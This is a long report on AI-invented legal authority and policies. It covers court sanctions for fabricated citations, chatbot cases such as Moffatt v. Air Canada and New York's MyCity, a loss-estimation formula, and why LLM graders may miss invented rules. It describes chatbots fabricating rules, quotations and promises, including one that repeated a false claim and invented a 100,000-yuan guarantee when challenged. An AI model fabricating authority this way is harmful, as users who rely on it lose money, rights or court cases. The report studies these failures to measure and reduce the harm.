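Most counts of these cases come from a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material that AI made up. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions for rulings in which a judge may have used AI. He doesn't track fake citations made without AI.

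eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to an entry eight days older than *Mata*, a ruling about a self-represented litigant (a party who appears in court without a lawyer). The database held 149 cases in early June 2025, 39 of them new in May. Demir reports that of the 2,203 cases it held by 19 October 2026, 1,264 dated from that year, which is more than four a day.

Self-represented litigants account for more of the recent cases than lawyers do. Of 100 entries, 50 from December 2025 and 50 from January 2026, Charlotin attributes 59 to self-represented litigants, 39 to lawyers, one to a judge and one to a prosecutor. This doesn't show that people without lawyers are more likely to believe a chatbot, because nobody knows how many people in either group used one. Self-represented litigants also have less access to the databases where they could check a chatbot's answers.

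Only 7 of the 100 entries name the AI tool. In most of the others, the court inferred from the fake citations that AI was responsible, so the record doesn't show what the person asked, what the answer looked like or whether anyone had doubts. Evidence about deference has to come from the minority of cases where a judge demanded an explanation.

### Whom the lawyers trusted

In those explanations, the lawyer often trusted someone or something else to have checked the AI's answer, and seldom simply read the answer and believed it.

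Markus Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that eight State Farm filings in a Los Angeles lawsuit over a damaged home cited seven cases that don't exist. Jacquelene Robinson, a lawyer for the insurer, had used Irys, an AI platform built for lawyers. She said she had wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations. Irys is in fact marketed as an alternative to Westlaw. If her account is accurate, she misunderstood what Irys did, and a warning that AI invents cases would have done little good because she thought the software had already dealt with that problem.

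In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026 names four lawyers. Kathryn Williams, for the city, cited four nonexistent cases in two filings. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, cited two more in her reply to one of those filings. Neither side noticed the other's fake citations. Judge Sharion Aycock found them while trying to decide the case.

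Wilson, who had used a drafting program called First Drafts, said she had not known that AI could invent cases, or even what a hallucinated case was. Aycock didn't believe her, because such cases had been so widely publicised. Williams could not claim ignorance, because she had attended several courses on AI and was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to check the software's output. She first told the court that her firm's research tool covered only the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said the tool was supposed to cover the region.

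The other two lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, were local counsel. The court's rules require local counsel so that a Mississippi lawyer is answerable for an out-of-state lawyer's case. Neither used AI or knew that the other lawyers had. Ridgeway discussed drafts with Wilson but didn't check the citations, and McClinton let Williams add his signature to documents McClinton hadn't read. Like LoDuca, they deferred to a colleague, so an invented case can get past several people who never decided to trust AI.

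A lawyer's account in *Lexos v. Overstock* shows how authority cues work on a reader. He received two drafts on the day they were due and read both in full. He told the US District Court for the District of Kansas that "none of the quotes or citations drew [his] attention", so he relied on the colleagues who had drafted them. The names, volume numbers and quotation marks were in the right places and gave him no reason to stop. The format was not the only cause, because he was also short of time and trusted his colleagues.

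*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, shows that a corrected brief can still contain false law. On 27 January 2026 the defendants reported that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up citations, quotations and legal principles. Richard Rollo, who had signed it, admitted the next day that he had used AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had deleted the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for a principle about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. In a letter on 29 January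 Rollo insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also criticised the other side for going to the court without first discussing the errors with him.

Rollo knew more about AI than most lawyers. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the search tool he used on the brief. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. By the time he filed the correction, he knew the AI had made errors, so deference to it probably doesn't explain what he kept. He may have looked only for the defects his opponents had described, or he may have liked the argument too much to give it up.

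### When judges adopt invented law

An invented case does more damage once a judge relies on it, because the ruling binds people. This happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce. The wife asked the trial court to reopen the divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't properly notified her of it. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, as American judges often ask one side's lawyer to do. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that AI had produced the cases. In June 2025 it cancelled the order, sent the dispute back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

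The wife in *Shahid* lost a ruling because of invented cases and had to appeal to get it reversed. It's less clear that the judge deferred to the cases themselves, because a judge who signs a lawyer's draft without looking up the citations is trusting the lawyer, much as LoDuca trusted Schwartz.

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers reported errors in them. A ruling by Julien Neals of New Jersey in a shareholder lawsuit contained made-up quotations. An order by Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes misquoted the law and named people who weren't part of the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, the judges said that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, and both drafts had gone out before the usual review. By this account, neither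 judge examined an invented authority and accepted it. Outside readers couldn't have known that, and had good reason to treat both orders as law until the judges withdrew them.

Some false quotations in rulings come from sources other than AI. Charlotin lists a Scottish employment tribunal's decision in *Peggie v. Fife Health Board*, where commentators found quotations that seemed made up and suspected AI. The tribunal corrected the quotations but denied using AI, and said the errors came from the judge's correspondence with a colleague.

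### How courts decide how severe to be

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the duty to verify in American federal courts. Anyone who signs a filing, including a self-represented litigant, certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their position. Castel held that a fake case is not existing law, so a court usually has to decide only whether the signer made a reasonable inquiry and how serious any failure was.

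Stating the law correctly doesn't help a lawyer who cited invented cases. Williams argued that her filings had stated Mississippi law correctly, even though the cases she cited for it didn't exist. Aycock rejected this argument, quoting an Alabama court that had called the same kind of coincidence "a stroke of pure luck". That court had reasoned that a lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use AI without checking.

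Courts disagree about how much the signer's state of mind matters. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the problem without a request from the other side can sanction the lawyer only after finding bad faith. Castel found it partly because Schwartz had avoided confirming what he suspected. In Mississippi, the test under Rule 11 is whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so an honest mistake is no defence. Aycock did consider bad faith before using the court's separate inherent powers, but she wrote that relying on unverified AI output was enough to establish it. "Bad faith" in these opinions covers both a lawyer who suspected a fake and one who never thought about it, so a finding of bad faith doesn't prove that the lawyer knew the material was fake.

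What lawyers do after someone catches the error often matters more than the error. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had confessed in March or April. A federal appeals court said much the same in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 decision that Aycock cites: it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction on a more forthcoming lawyer. Some of the excuses that courts have rejected are:

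- **Typing errors.** Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026) the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. Their side had defended the errors as mere typos.
- **The wrong draft.** In *Penland v. United States* (July 2026), according to EDRM's *Glass Houses Proverb*, a lawyer disowned his own brief as "the wrong corrected brief". The court replied that a lawyer who signs and files a brief owns it. Brinsa describes a Justice Department lawyer who also blamed a mistaken draft and didn't mention that he had used AI. The department's ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.
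- **Silence.** The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an Oregon court that penalised a lawyer for doing nothing about fake citations for seven months after learning of them, until judges questioned him in person.

Some lawyers cite invented law again after being caught, which makes the misconduct worse. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York case in which the other side found six fake cases in a lawyer's opening brief. The lawyer called them formatting errors and cited more fake cases in the same response. His next brief admitted "a serious error" but contained still more, bringing the total to 23. Wilson apologised to Judge Aycock in January 2026, then two months later filed documents with invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock said that she could not punish Wilson for conduct in another court, but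 concluded that the apology had been insincere.

Judges also consider the effect on the case. In *Withers*, the fake cases prevented Aycock from ruling on the city's request to decide the case without a trial. She cancelled the trial, planned for March 2026, and removed all four lawyers. Withers and the city had 60 days to find new ones. The court would dismiss Withers's claim if he neither found a lawyer nor chose to represent himself, though he had written none of the filings. The penalty probably harmed the clients more than the fake cases had.

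### The range of penalties

Oregon's Court of Appeals has come closest to a price list. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (2025) it charged $500 per invented citation, and double that whenever a lawyer misquoted a source or misstated the law. Two false citations and one false quotation therefore cost the lawyers in that case 2 × $500 + $1,000 = $2,000. Most courts decide case by case, and the results vary widely:

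| Case | Who was at fault | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Gharavi v. Google* (2026) | Lawyer | None |
| *Ringo* (2025) | Lawyers | $2,000, brief struck out |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | Lawyer | $2,500 |
| *Withers* (2026) | Four lawyers | $1,000 to $3,500 each; removal from the case; two-year bar from the court for two of them |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Two lawyers and their firm | $5,000 |
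| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025) | Lead lawyer and, the court suspected, a client | $15,500, other side's legal fees, claims permanently dismissed |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) | Lawyers | $59,500 |
| *Howell v. Vashisht-Rota* (2025) | Self-represented litigant | $64,235 in fines and costs |

The size of a penalty is a poor measure of harm. Large sums often include the other side's legal costs, which Avianca never asked for in *Mata*. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that the court in *Couvrette* dismissed the claims because evidence suggested that the client had taken part. In *Jordan*, the judge wrote that the worst misconduct came after the lawyers had had time to find and disclose their errors. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the court in *Leiske* found that Rollo had shown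 a lack of care but chose not to penalise his firm.

Many people receive only a warning or reprimand. In the 100 database entries from December 2025 and January 2026, this was the only listed outcome for 29 of the 59 self-represented litigants, but for only 8 of the 39 lawyers. Judges expect less of people with no legal training, and one of the factors Aycock lists is whether the person responsible had any. Rule 11 also limits a sanction to what is needed to deter others, so a court that thinks a public reprimand is enough should impose nothing more.

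A few judges have treated the error as innocent. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that Bloomberg Law, an established research service, had reported. The court refused to impose sanctions because relying on Bloomberg was neither reckless nor dishonest. In *Mata*, Castel similarly distinguished Schwartz and LoDuca from a young lawyer in an earlier case who had repeated a client's false sworn statement with no reason to suspect it. Both decisions excuse deference to a source that normally deserves it. Courts have not extended that excuse to reliance on chatbots, and the court in *Fletcher* held that lawyers can no longer claim they didn't know the risk.

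Courts can treat similar conduct differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which three lawyers broke the rules and the court sanctioned two. The court spared the local counsel, who took responsibility but said he had received the filing at the last minute. Ridgeway and McClinton also took responsibility for filings they hadn't written, but Aycock fined each of them $1,000 and removed them from the case.

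### New verification rules

Lawyers already have a duty to check what they cite, and new rules mostly make that duty explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed changing its rule on honesty towards courts so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the change had not taken effect by October. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to amendments under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Demir describes both proposals and notes that California has required its courts since September 2025 to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with invented output. Such policies aim to prevent errors like those of Neals and Wingate.

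The Texas wording covers more of the problem. It applies to anyone who signs a filing, so it should reach self-represented litigants, whereas California's professional rules bind only lawyers. It also names holdings, so it covers a real case cited for something it never decided, as in *Leiske*. This matters because invented law has become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law".

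Florida's appeal courts have enforced an existing rule that a lawyer who signs an appeal brief certifies that there are "good grounds" to support it. In *Russell v. Mells* (December 2025), a Florida court wrote that it must refer a lawyer to the state bar if she cites imaginary authorities, even if she did not mean to mislead anyone.

It is uncertain whether such rules change behaviour. Williams ignored her firm's written policy requiring verification. None of these proposals requires signers to name the database in which they opened each case. That requirement might make a certificate work better, because someone who had not looked would have to lie.

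### Deference, haste or indifference

The court record is the best evidence that people rely on invented law even when they risk punishment. It is much weaker evidence of deference, because a lawyer can file a fake case without believing it is real. The lawyer may be in a hurry and hope the citation is right, or may not care whether the case exists.

The only way to tell the explanations apart is to look at what people did when they had time or a reason to check. Haste seems to explain the conduct of Jason Greaves, a lawyer for a former Homeland Security official. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that he blamed "tight time constraints" for using Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion that contained invented quotations. Wilson and the lawyer in *LeTennier* seem more indifferent than rushed, since both filed more fakes after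 learning about the earlier ones. Schwartz's conduct in March 2023 is the best candidate for deference. Avianca had warned him and he had time to act on the warning, but by his own account he still assumed that the cases existed.

Lawyers have an incentive to describe what they did as deference, because "I believed it" sounds better than "I didn't care" and may avoid a finding of bad faith. Their accounts therefore probably overstate how often they were sincerely misled. Judges probably understate it, because they infer what a lawyer believed from what a competent lawyer should have known.

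Almost everyone in the record also cited invented law that helped them. Schwartz wanted cases to rescue a late claim, and ChatGPT supplied some. He may have believed in them as much from wishful thinking as from deference to a federal court's name. The Cursor customers had no such motive, since the invented rule went against them. Court records contain very little evidence about whether people accept an invented rule that works against them, which is the situation studied in obedience research. The people most likely to accept one would drop a claim or pay money they didn't owe, and never file anything.

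Those people also have no opponent to check what the AI tells them. In court, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and usually a database to search, and a judge may look too. These checks sometimes fail. Nobody in *Withers* caught the other side's fakes, and in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations in one side's opening brief were fabricated. The Akron Legal News reports that the court refused to award the other side its legal costs because its lawyers had neither detected nor reported the fabrications. If paid lawyers miss errors on that scale, a tenant reading a chatbot's answer at home will probably miss more.

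Charlotin's count doesn't show how often court filings contain fakes, because it includes only those that a court noticed and that he or his contributors found. If courts noticed twice as many, the count would double even if lawyers filed no more than before. Part of the growth since 2025 must come from courts watching more closely, and nobody knows how much. Nonexistent cases are also easier to detect than false accounts of real ones, so the database probably understates the share of false accounts.

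Researchers could avoid most of these problems by checking every citation in a random sample of several thousand recent briefs, including ones that nobody has complained about. They could then compare lawyers who had weeks to write with lawyers who had days. If both groups cited invented law equally often, haste would be a poor explanation, and deference or indifference would be a better one.

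## Estimating harm to customers, citizens and public bodies

When a customer-service chatbot invents a rule, usually no opposing lawyer looks it up and no judge writes an opinion about it. So an organisation that wants to measure the harm has to estimate it from its own records.

### A way to estimate the loss

The estimate multiplies four quantities and subtracts whatever someone puts right in time:

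$$\text{expected loss} = N \times r \times a \times L \times (1 - c)$$

N is the number of people who ask, r is the share who receive an invented rule, a is the share of recipients who act on it, and L is the average loss to each person who acts. The last term, c, is the share of the loss that someone corrects before it becomes permanent.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers one question each from 10,000 customers about refunds in a year, and wrongly tells 2% of them, or 200 people, that a rule bars a refund the shop in fact gives. If 60% of those 200 give up, and each was due £80, then 120 customers lose a total of £9,600. If the shop notices the error and refunds a quarter of that money, the loss falls to £7,200.

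The shop can estimate r by comparing a random sample of answers with the written policy. If it checks 500 answers and finds 10 inventions, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. From this sampling uncertainty alone, the estimated loss could be between about £5,300 and £17,300 before any correction.

The share of customers who act on the invented rule is harder to measure, because some people never claim a refund even when they know they can. Suppose 20% of customers who get the right answer also don't claim. Then the invented rule accounts for only 40 of the 60 percentage points, and caused a loss of £6,400. The shop can find this baseline by comparing customers who got the invented answer with similar ones who got the correct one.

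A severe loss can also go unnoticed in an average. The same £9,600 could be 119 people losing £40 each and one losing £4,840. The shop keeps the money it should have paid these customers, and nothing in its accounts will look wrong.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, recorded one customer's loss to the cent in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and its chatbot wrote that a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

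The real policy, which the chatbot's answer linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, C$845.38 for the flight back. Moffatt telephoned the airline on the first day and learned that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late applications, so speaking to a human did not expose the error.

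Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline would update the chatbot. Moffatt did not accept a C$200 coupon and brought a claim without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't give the tribunal a copy.

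Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The dispute over reliance matters most for invented policies. Air Canada said Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Courts have shown no such sympathy to lawyers who trusted a chatbot, but lawyers have a duty to check.

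The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages seem to be C$20 too low, because the tribunal made two C$10 errors in adding up the fares.

The case is good evidence that a person acted on an invented policy and lost money, but poor evidence about language models. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have been repeating a sentence an employee had written. No one outside the airline knows how many other travellers read the same answer before the airline dealt with it, and few of them would have pursued about C$800 for 15 months.

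### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's official MyCity chatbot gave users false information about the law. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in autumn 2023 to help business owners look up city rules. Reporters from two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes the results. The chatbot could not correctly state the minimum wage, and it told businesses that they could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse cash, although a 2020 city law required them to accept cash. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy.

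Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had seen the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that he alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." After the reporters published their findings, Adams promised to fix the chatbot. The city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a notice telling users not to treat its answers as legal advice. Such general notices have had little effect in experiments, and this one undercut the purpose of a service for looking up the law.

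In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down. The city reportedly spent nearly $600,000 building the chatbot's foundations, but that figure doesn't measure the harm from its false answers.

Most of that second cost would have fallen on people who never used the chatbot. A restaurant owner who believes the answer about tips gains money at the staff's expense, so L has to include everyone affected by each user's decision. For example, if an owner takes $20 a week from each of 15 employees, the staff together lose $15,600 in a year because of one answer. Neither article identifies a business that followed the advice, so the actual harm could be anything from nothing to a large sum.

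### When an institution repeats the invention

An invented source becomes more credible when an official body cites it. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that AI errors gain legitimacy each time a professional reuses them, until readers can't tell them from real knowledge. One of his examples is a May 2025 report from the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission that cited fabricated sources, probably generated by AI. Officials first dismissed the problem as "formatting issues" and then released a revised version. Haber explains how such errors could spread but doesn't measure how often they do.

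Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained invented law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that don't exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a judge's ruling in *Amato*, a case about the government's unlawful "robodebt" scheme for recovering welfare payments.

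In October 2025 the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which dropped the quotation and disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department had accepted and published the original, but said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. If so, the false quotation may not have changed any decision. But a reader who wanted to know whether automated penalties were lawful would still have found what looked like a court's answer in a report published by a government department.

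In October 2025, a safety panel led by Birmingham City Council decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the next month. The panel relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a committee of MPs that his force did not use AI, but in January 2026 he wrote to the committee that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month.

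The supporters who had to stay away never saw Copilot's answer, so they could not have checked it. They were obeying a genuine decision by a body with the power to make it. The police's evidence had other faults, which an official review criticised, so the panel might well have barred the supporters even without the invented match.

In such cases the number of people who read the AI's answer hardly matters, and a different estimate works better:

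$$\text{expected loss} = \text{people bound by the decision} \times \text{chance the invention changed it} \times \text{average loss}$$

If a ban costs 1,000 people £50 each, and there is a 20% chance that the panel would have decided otherwise without the false record, the expected loss is £10,000. The 20% is a judgement about what officials would have done, and it is usually the weakest part of the estimate.

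### Who pays for the error

Rulings in 2026 dealt with companies that had put a chatbot on their own website, as Air Canada did, and with providers, which run a general AI service for the public.

In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for a chatbot provider. A student had asked the chatbot about a university, and it made up a campus. When he objected, it repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the same court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports. The promise was also an invented policy, because the company had made no such commitment.

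Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* sets out the court's three findings. AI is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the provider. The chatbot is a service, so the provider would be liable only if it was at fault. The provider was not at fault, because it had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucination, and in any case the student had shown no actual harm. Neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese courts are strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

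The Hangzhou result is more consistent with *Moffatt* than it seems. Rivers awarded damages because Air Canada had been careless and Moffatt had lost money, not because the chatbot's policy bound the airline like a contract. The student in Hangzhou could prove neither carelessness nor loss.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick". Its chatbot had called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". The doctors had no specialist qualification, and the last two titles don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment.

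Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained nothing false about the doctors. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. After the complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the court took this as proof that the company had been in control of the answers all along. The court did not decide whether a company would also be liable for a false answer that a user provoked with a slanted question.

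The company also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The court disagreed, saying that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It did not base this on an experiment. The order forbids the company to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and requires it to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June because the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

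Later in May, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to a provider, Google, whose AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The court largely granted an interim injunction (LG München I, 2026). Search engines are normally liable for other people's content only after someone reports it, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they made claims that none of the linked pages contained. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the theory of liability as unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

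Google told the court that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't remove liability for making it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google has announced that it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

Google won a different case in Berlin on 1 June. A perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that named its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court found no trademark use by Google, because the text stayed close to the search results and each statement had a supporting link. An invented rule goes beyond any genuine source, so it looks more like the Munich case. But the Munich claimants were companies that the AI had defamed. Someone who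 lost money by believing a false rule in an AI Overview would need a different legal claim, which neither court considered.

The closest American case to invented authority involves an invented official action. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. No such lawsuit existed. The complaint says that customers cancelled contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts without deciding who was right.

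In July Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let another claim go ahead, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. The judge made no finding of liability. At that stage she had to accept his factual allegations as true, and Google had conceded, for the purposes of the motion to dismiss, that AI output can be defamatory.

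Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received the false statements. That number came from Google's AI, and Google called it unreliable. A language model can invent a user count as easily as the section number of a law, so estimates of how many people received a false statement should come from the company's logs.

None of these 2026 rulings awarded damages to a person who had followed an invented rule. *Moffatt* remains the clearest example of such an award, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts.

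### Why invented prohibitions go unreported

Moffatt found out that the policy was false because Air Canada refused to honour it. Invented permissions usually come to light this way. The customer asks for what the chatbot promised, an employee refuses, and the customer can then complain about the refusal, with a screenshot as evidence.

An invented prohibition is harder to detect. A customer who believes that refunds are impossible doesn't ask for one, so no employee has to apply the rule and discover that it is false. The customer may feel cheated by the policy but has no reason to think the chatbot made it up.

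A complaints log can greatly undercount invented prohibitions. Suppose a chatbot tells 200 people about an invented right to a refund and another 200 about an invented ban on refunds, and 60% of each group act on what they read. In the first group, 120 people apply, the company refuses them all, and half complain, which makes 60 complaints. In the second, 120 give up, and perhaps 5% of them later learn the real policy and complain, which makes 6. The log then contains ten complaints about invented permissions for every one about an invented prohibition, although the chatbot produced equal numbers of each. A company that used the log to decide what to fix would neglect the invented prohibitions.

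People do discover some invented prohibitions. Cursor's users exposed the one-device rule within hours because it affected many of them at once and they compared notes in public. But someone who asks a council's chatbot about a benefit usually has nobody to compare answers with. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for £60 a week, and she finds out 30 weeks later, she may have lost £1,800.

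False permission to do something illegal can also go unnoticed if the person it harms doesn't know the law. A tenant whose landlord refuses her voucher may never learn that the refusal was illegal or that a city chatbot told him it was allowed. Reporters found MyCity's errors by asking it questions rather than waiting for a victim to come forward.

Organisations can do the same by testing the chatbot with questions whose true answer is "yes, you can" and counting how often the answer it gives is no. They can also search their logs for every answer that turned someone away, check those answers against the real policy, and contact the people who received a false one. This lets the organisation find out how many gave up and repay them, which raises c.

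### Invented rules that cause no loss

Many invented rules probably do no damage. The reader may ignore the answer, or may already have planned to do what it requires. A chatbot can also give a tenant the right notice period but cite the wrong section number. A wrong section number in a court filing could bring a fine, but it does not harm a tenant who only needs to know when to move out.

Disbelief can also prevent harm. Cai describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim.

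Other invented rules lead people to do more than the law requires. If a chatbot tells a small business to keep its receipts for seven years when the law requires five, the business uses some extra storage space, and the records may turn out to be useful. If it tells a landlord to give 28 days' notice when the law requires 21, the tenant gains the week that the landlord loses. An estimate that counts only the landlord's loss would overstate the harm to society.

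Caution can also cause harm. An invented permit requirement could stop someone from opening a shop, and an invented safety rule could keep a patient from taking a medicine she needs. Estimators should therefore give each rule its own value for L, which may be zero or negative, before averaging the values.

The estimate should also account for what would have happened without the chatbot. Human staff misstate policies too, and a person with no chatbot might get no answer at all. If the shop's employees would have invented a rule against refunds in 1% of their answers, customers would have lost half of the £9,600 anyway, and replacing them with the chatbot caused an extra £4,800 in losses.

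## Why graders rate invented authority as harmless, and how to test them

Companies learn how a chatbot behaves partly from graders, which are people or models that score its answers for quality or harm. Research papers call a model used this way an "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use the scores to compare models and train new ones. If graders rate invented rules as harmless, a company may never find out about them, because people who believe an invented prohibition rarely complain.

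Suppose a council's chatbot tells a carer, "Under Circular 12/2025 of the Department for Local Services, carers who have moved house must wait 26 weeks before applying for the weekly allowance." In this made-up example, neither the circular nor the waiting period exists, and the carer could apply today. A grader looking for harm sees a polite answer about a benefit and may well pass it. There are at least five possible reasons:

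| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scoring guide covers dangerous content, not truth | Inferred |
| The grader can't look the rule up | Tested on citations |
| Authority cues raise the grader's trust | Tested, mostly with academic-style citations; mixed results |
| Advice to obey a rule looks responsible | Inferred |
| The harm comes later, outside the text | Inferred |

Researchers have measured how well graders spot false answers or citations. But nobody appears to have asked graders to rate the harm of invented rules, so we don't know how often graders rate them as harmless.

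### What the scoring guide covers

A grading guide that lists weapons, abuse and self-harm gives a grader no reason to mark down an answer that states a false waiting period. The benchmark in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) works this way. It follows the common principle that an AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. It measures harmlessness with safety tests, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and honesty with tests of world knowledge. An invented official circular would therefore lower the honesty score and leave the harmlessness score unchanged. The division is reasonable, but the harmlessness score alone doesn't show whether a model invents rules.

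Feuer and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark answers on correctness, completeness, style, conciseness and safety. Across 12,000 judgments, the marks for correctness, completeness and style tended to rise and fall together, while the safety marks were almost unrelated to the others. This fits the idea that graders treat safety and truth separately, but the evidence is weak because most questions were on technical subjects such as programming, where few answers could be dangerous.

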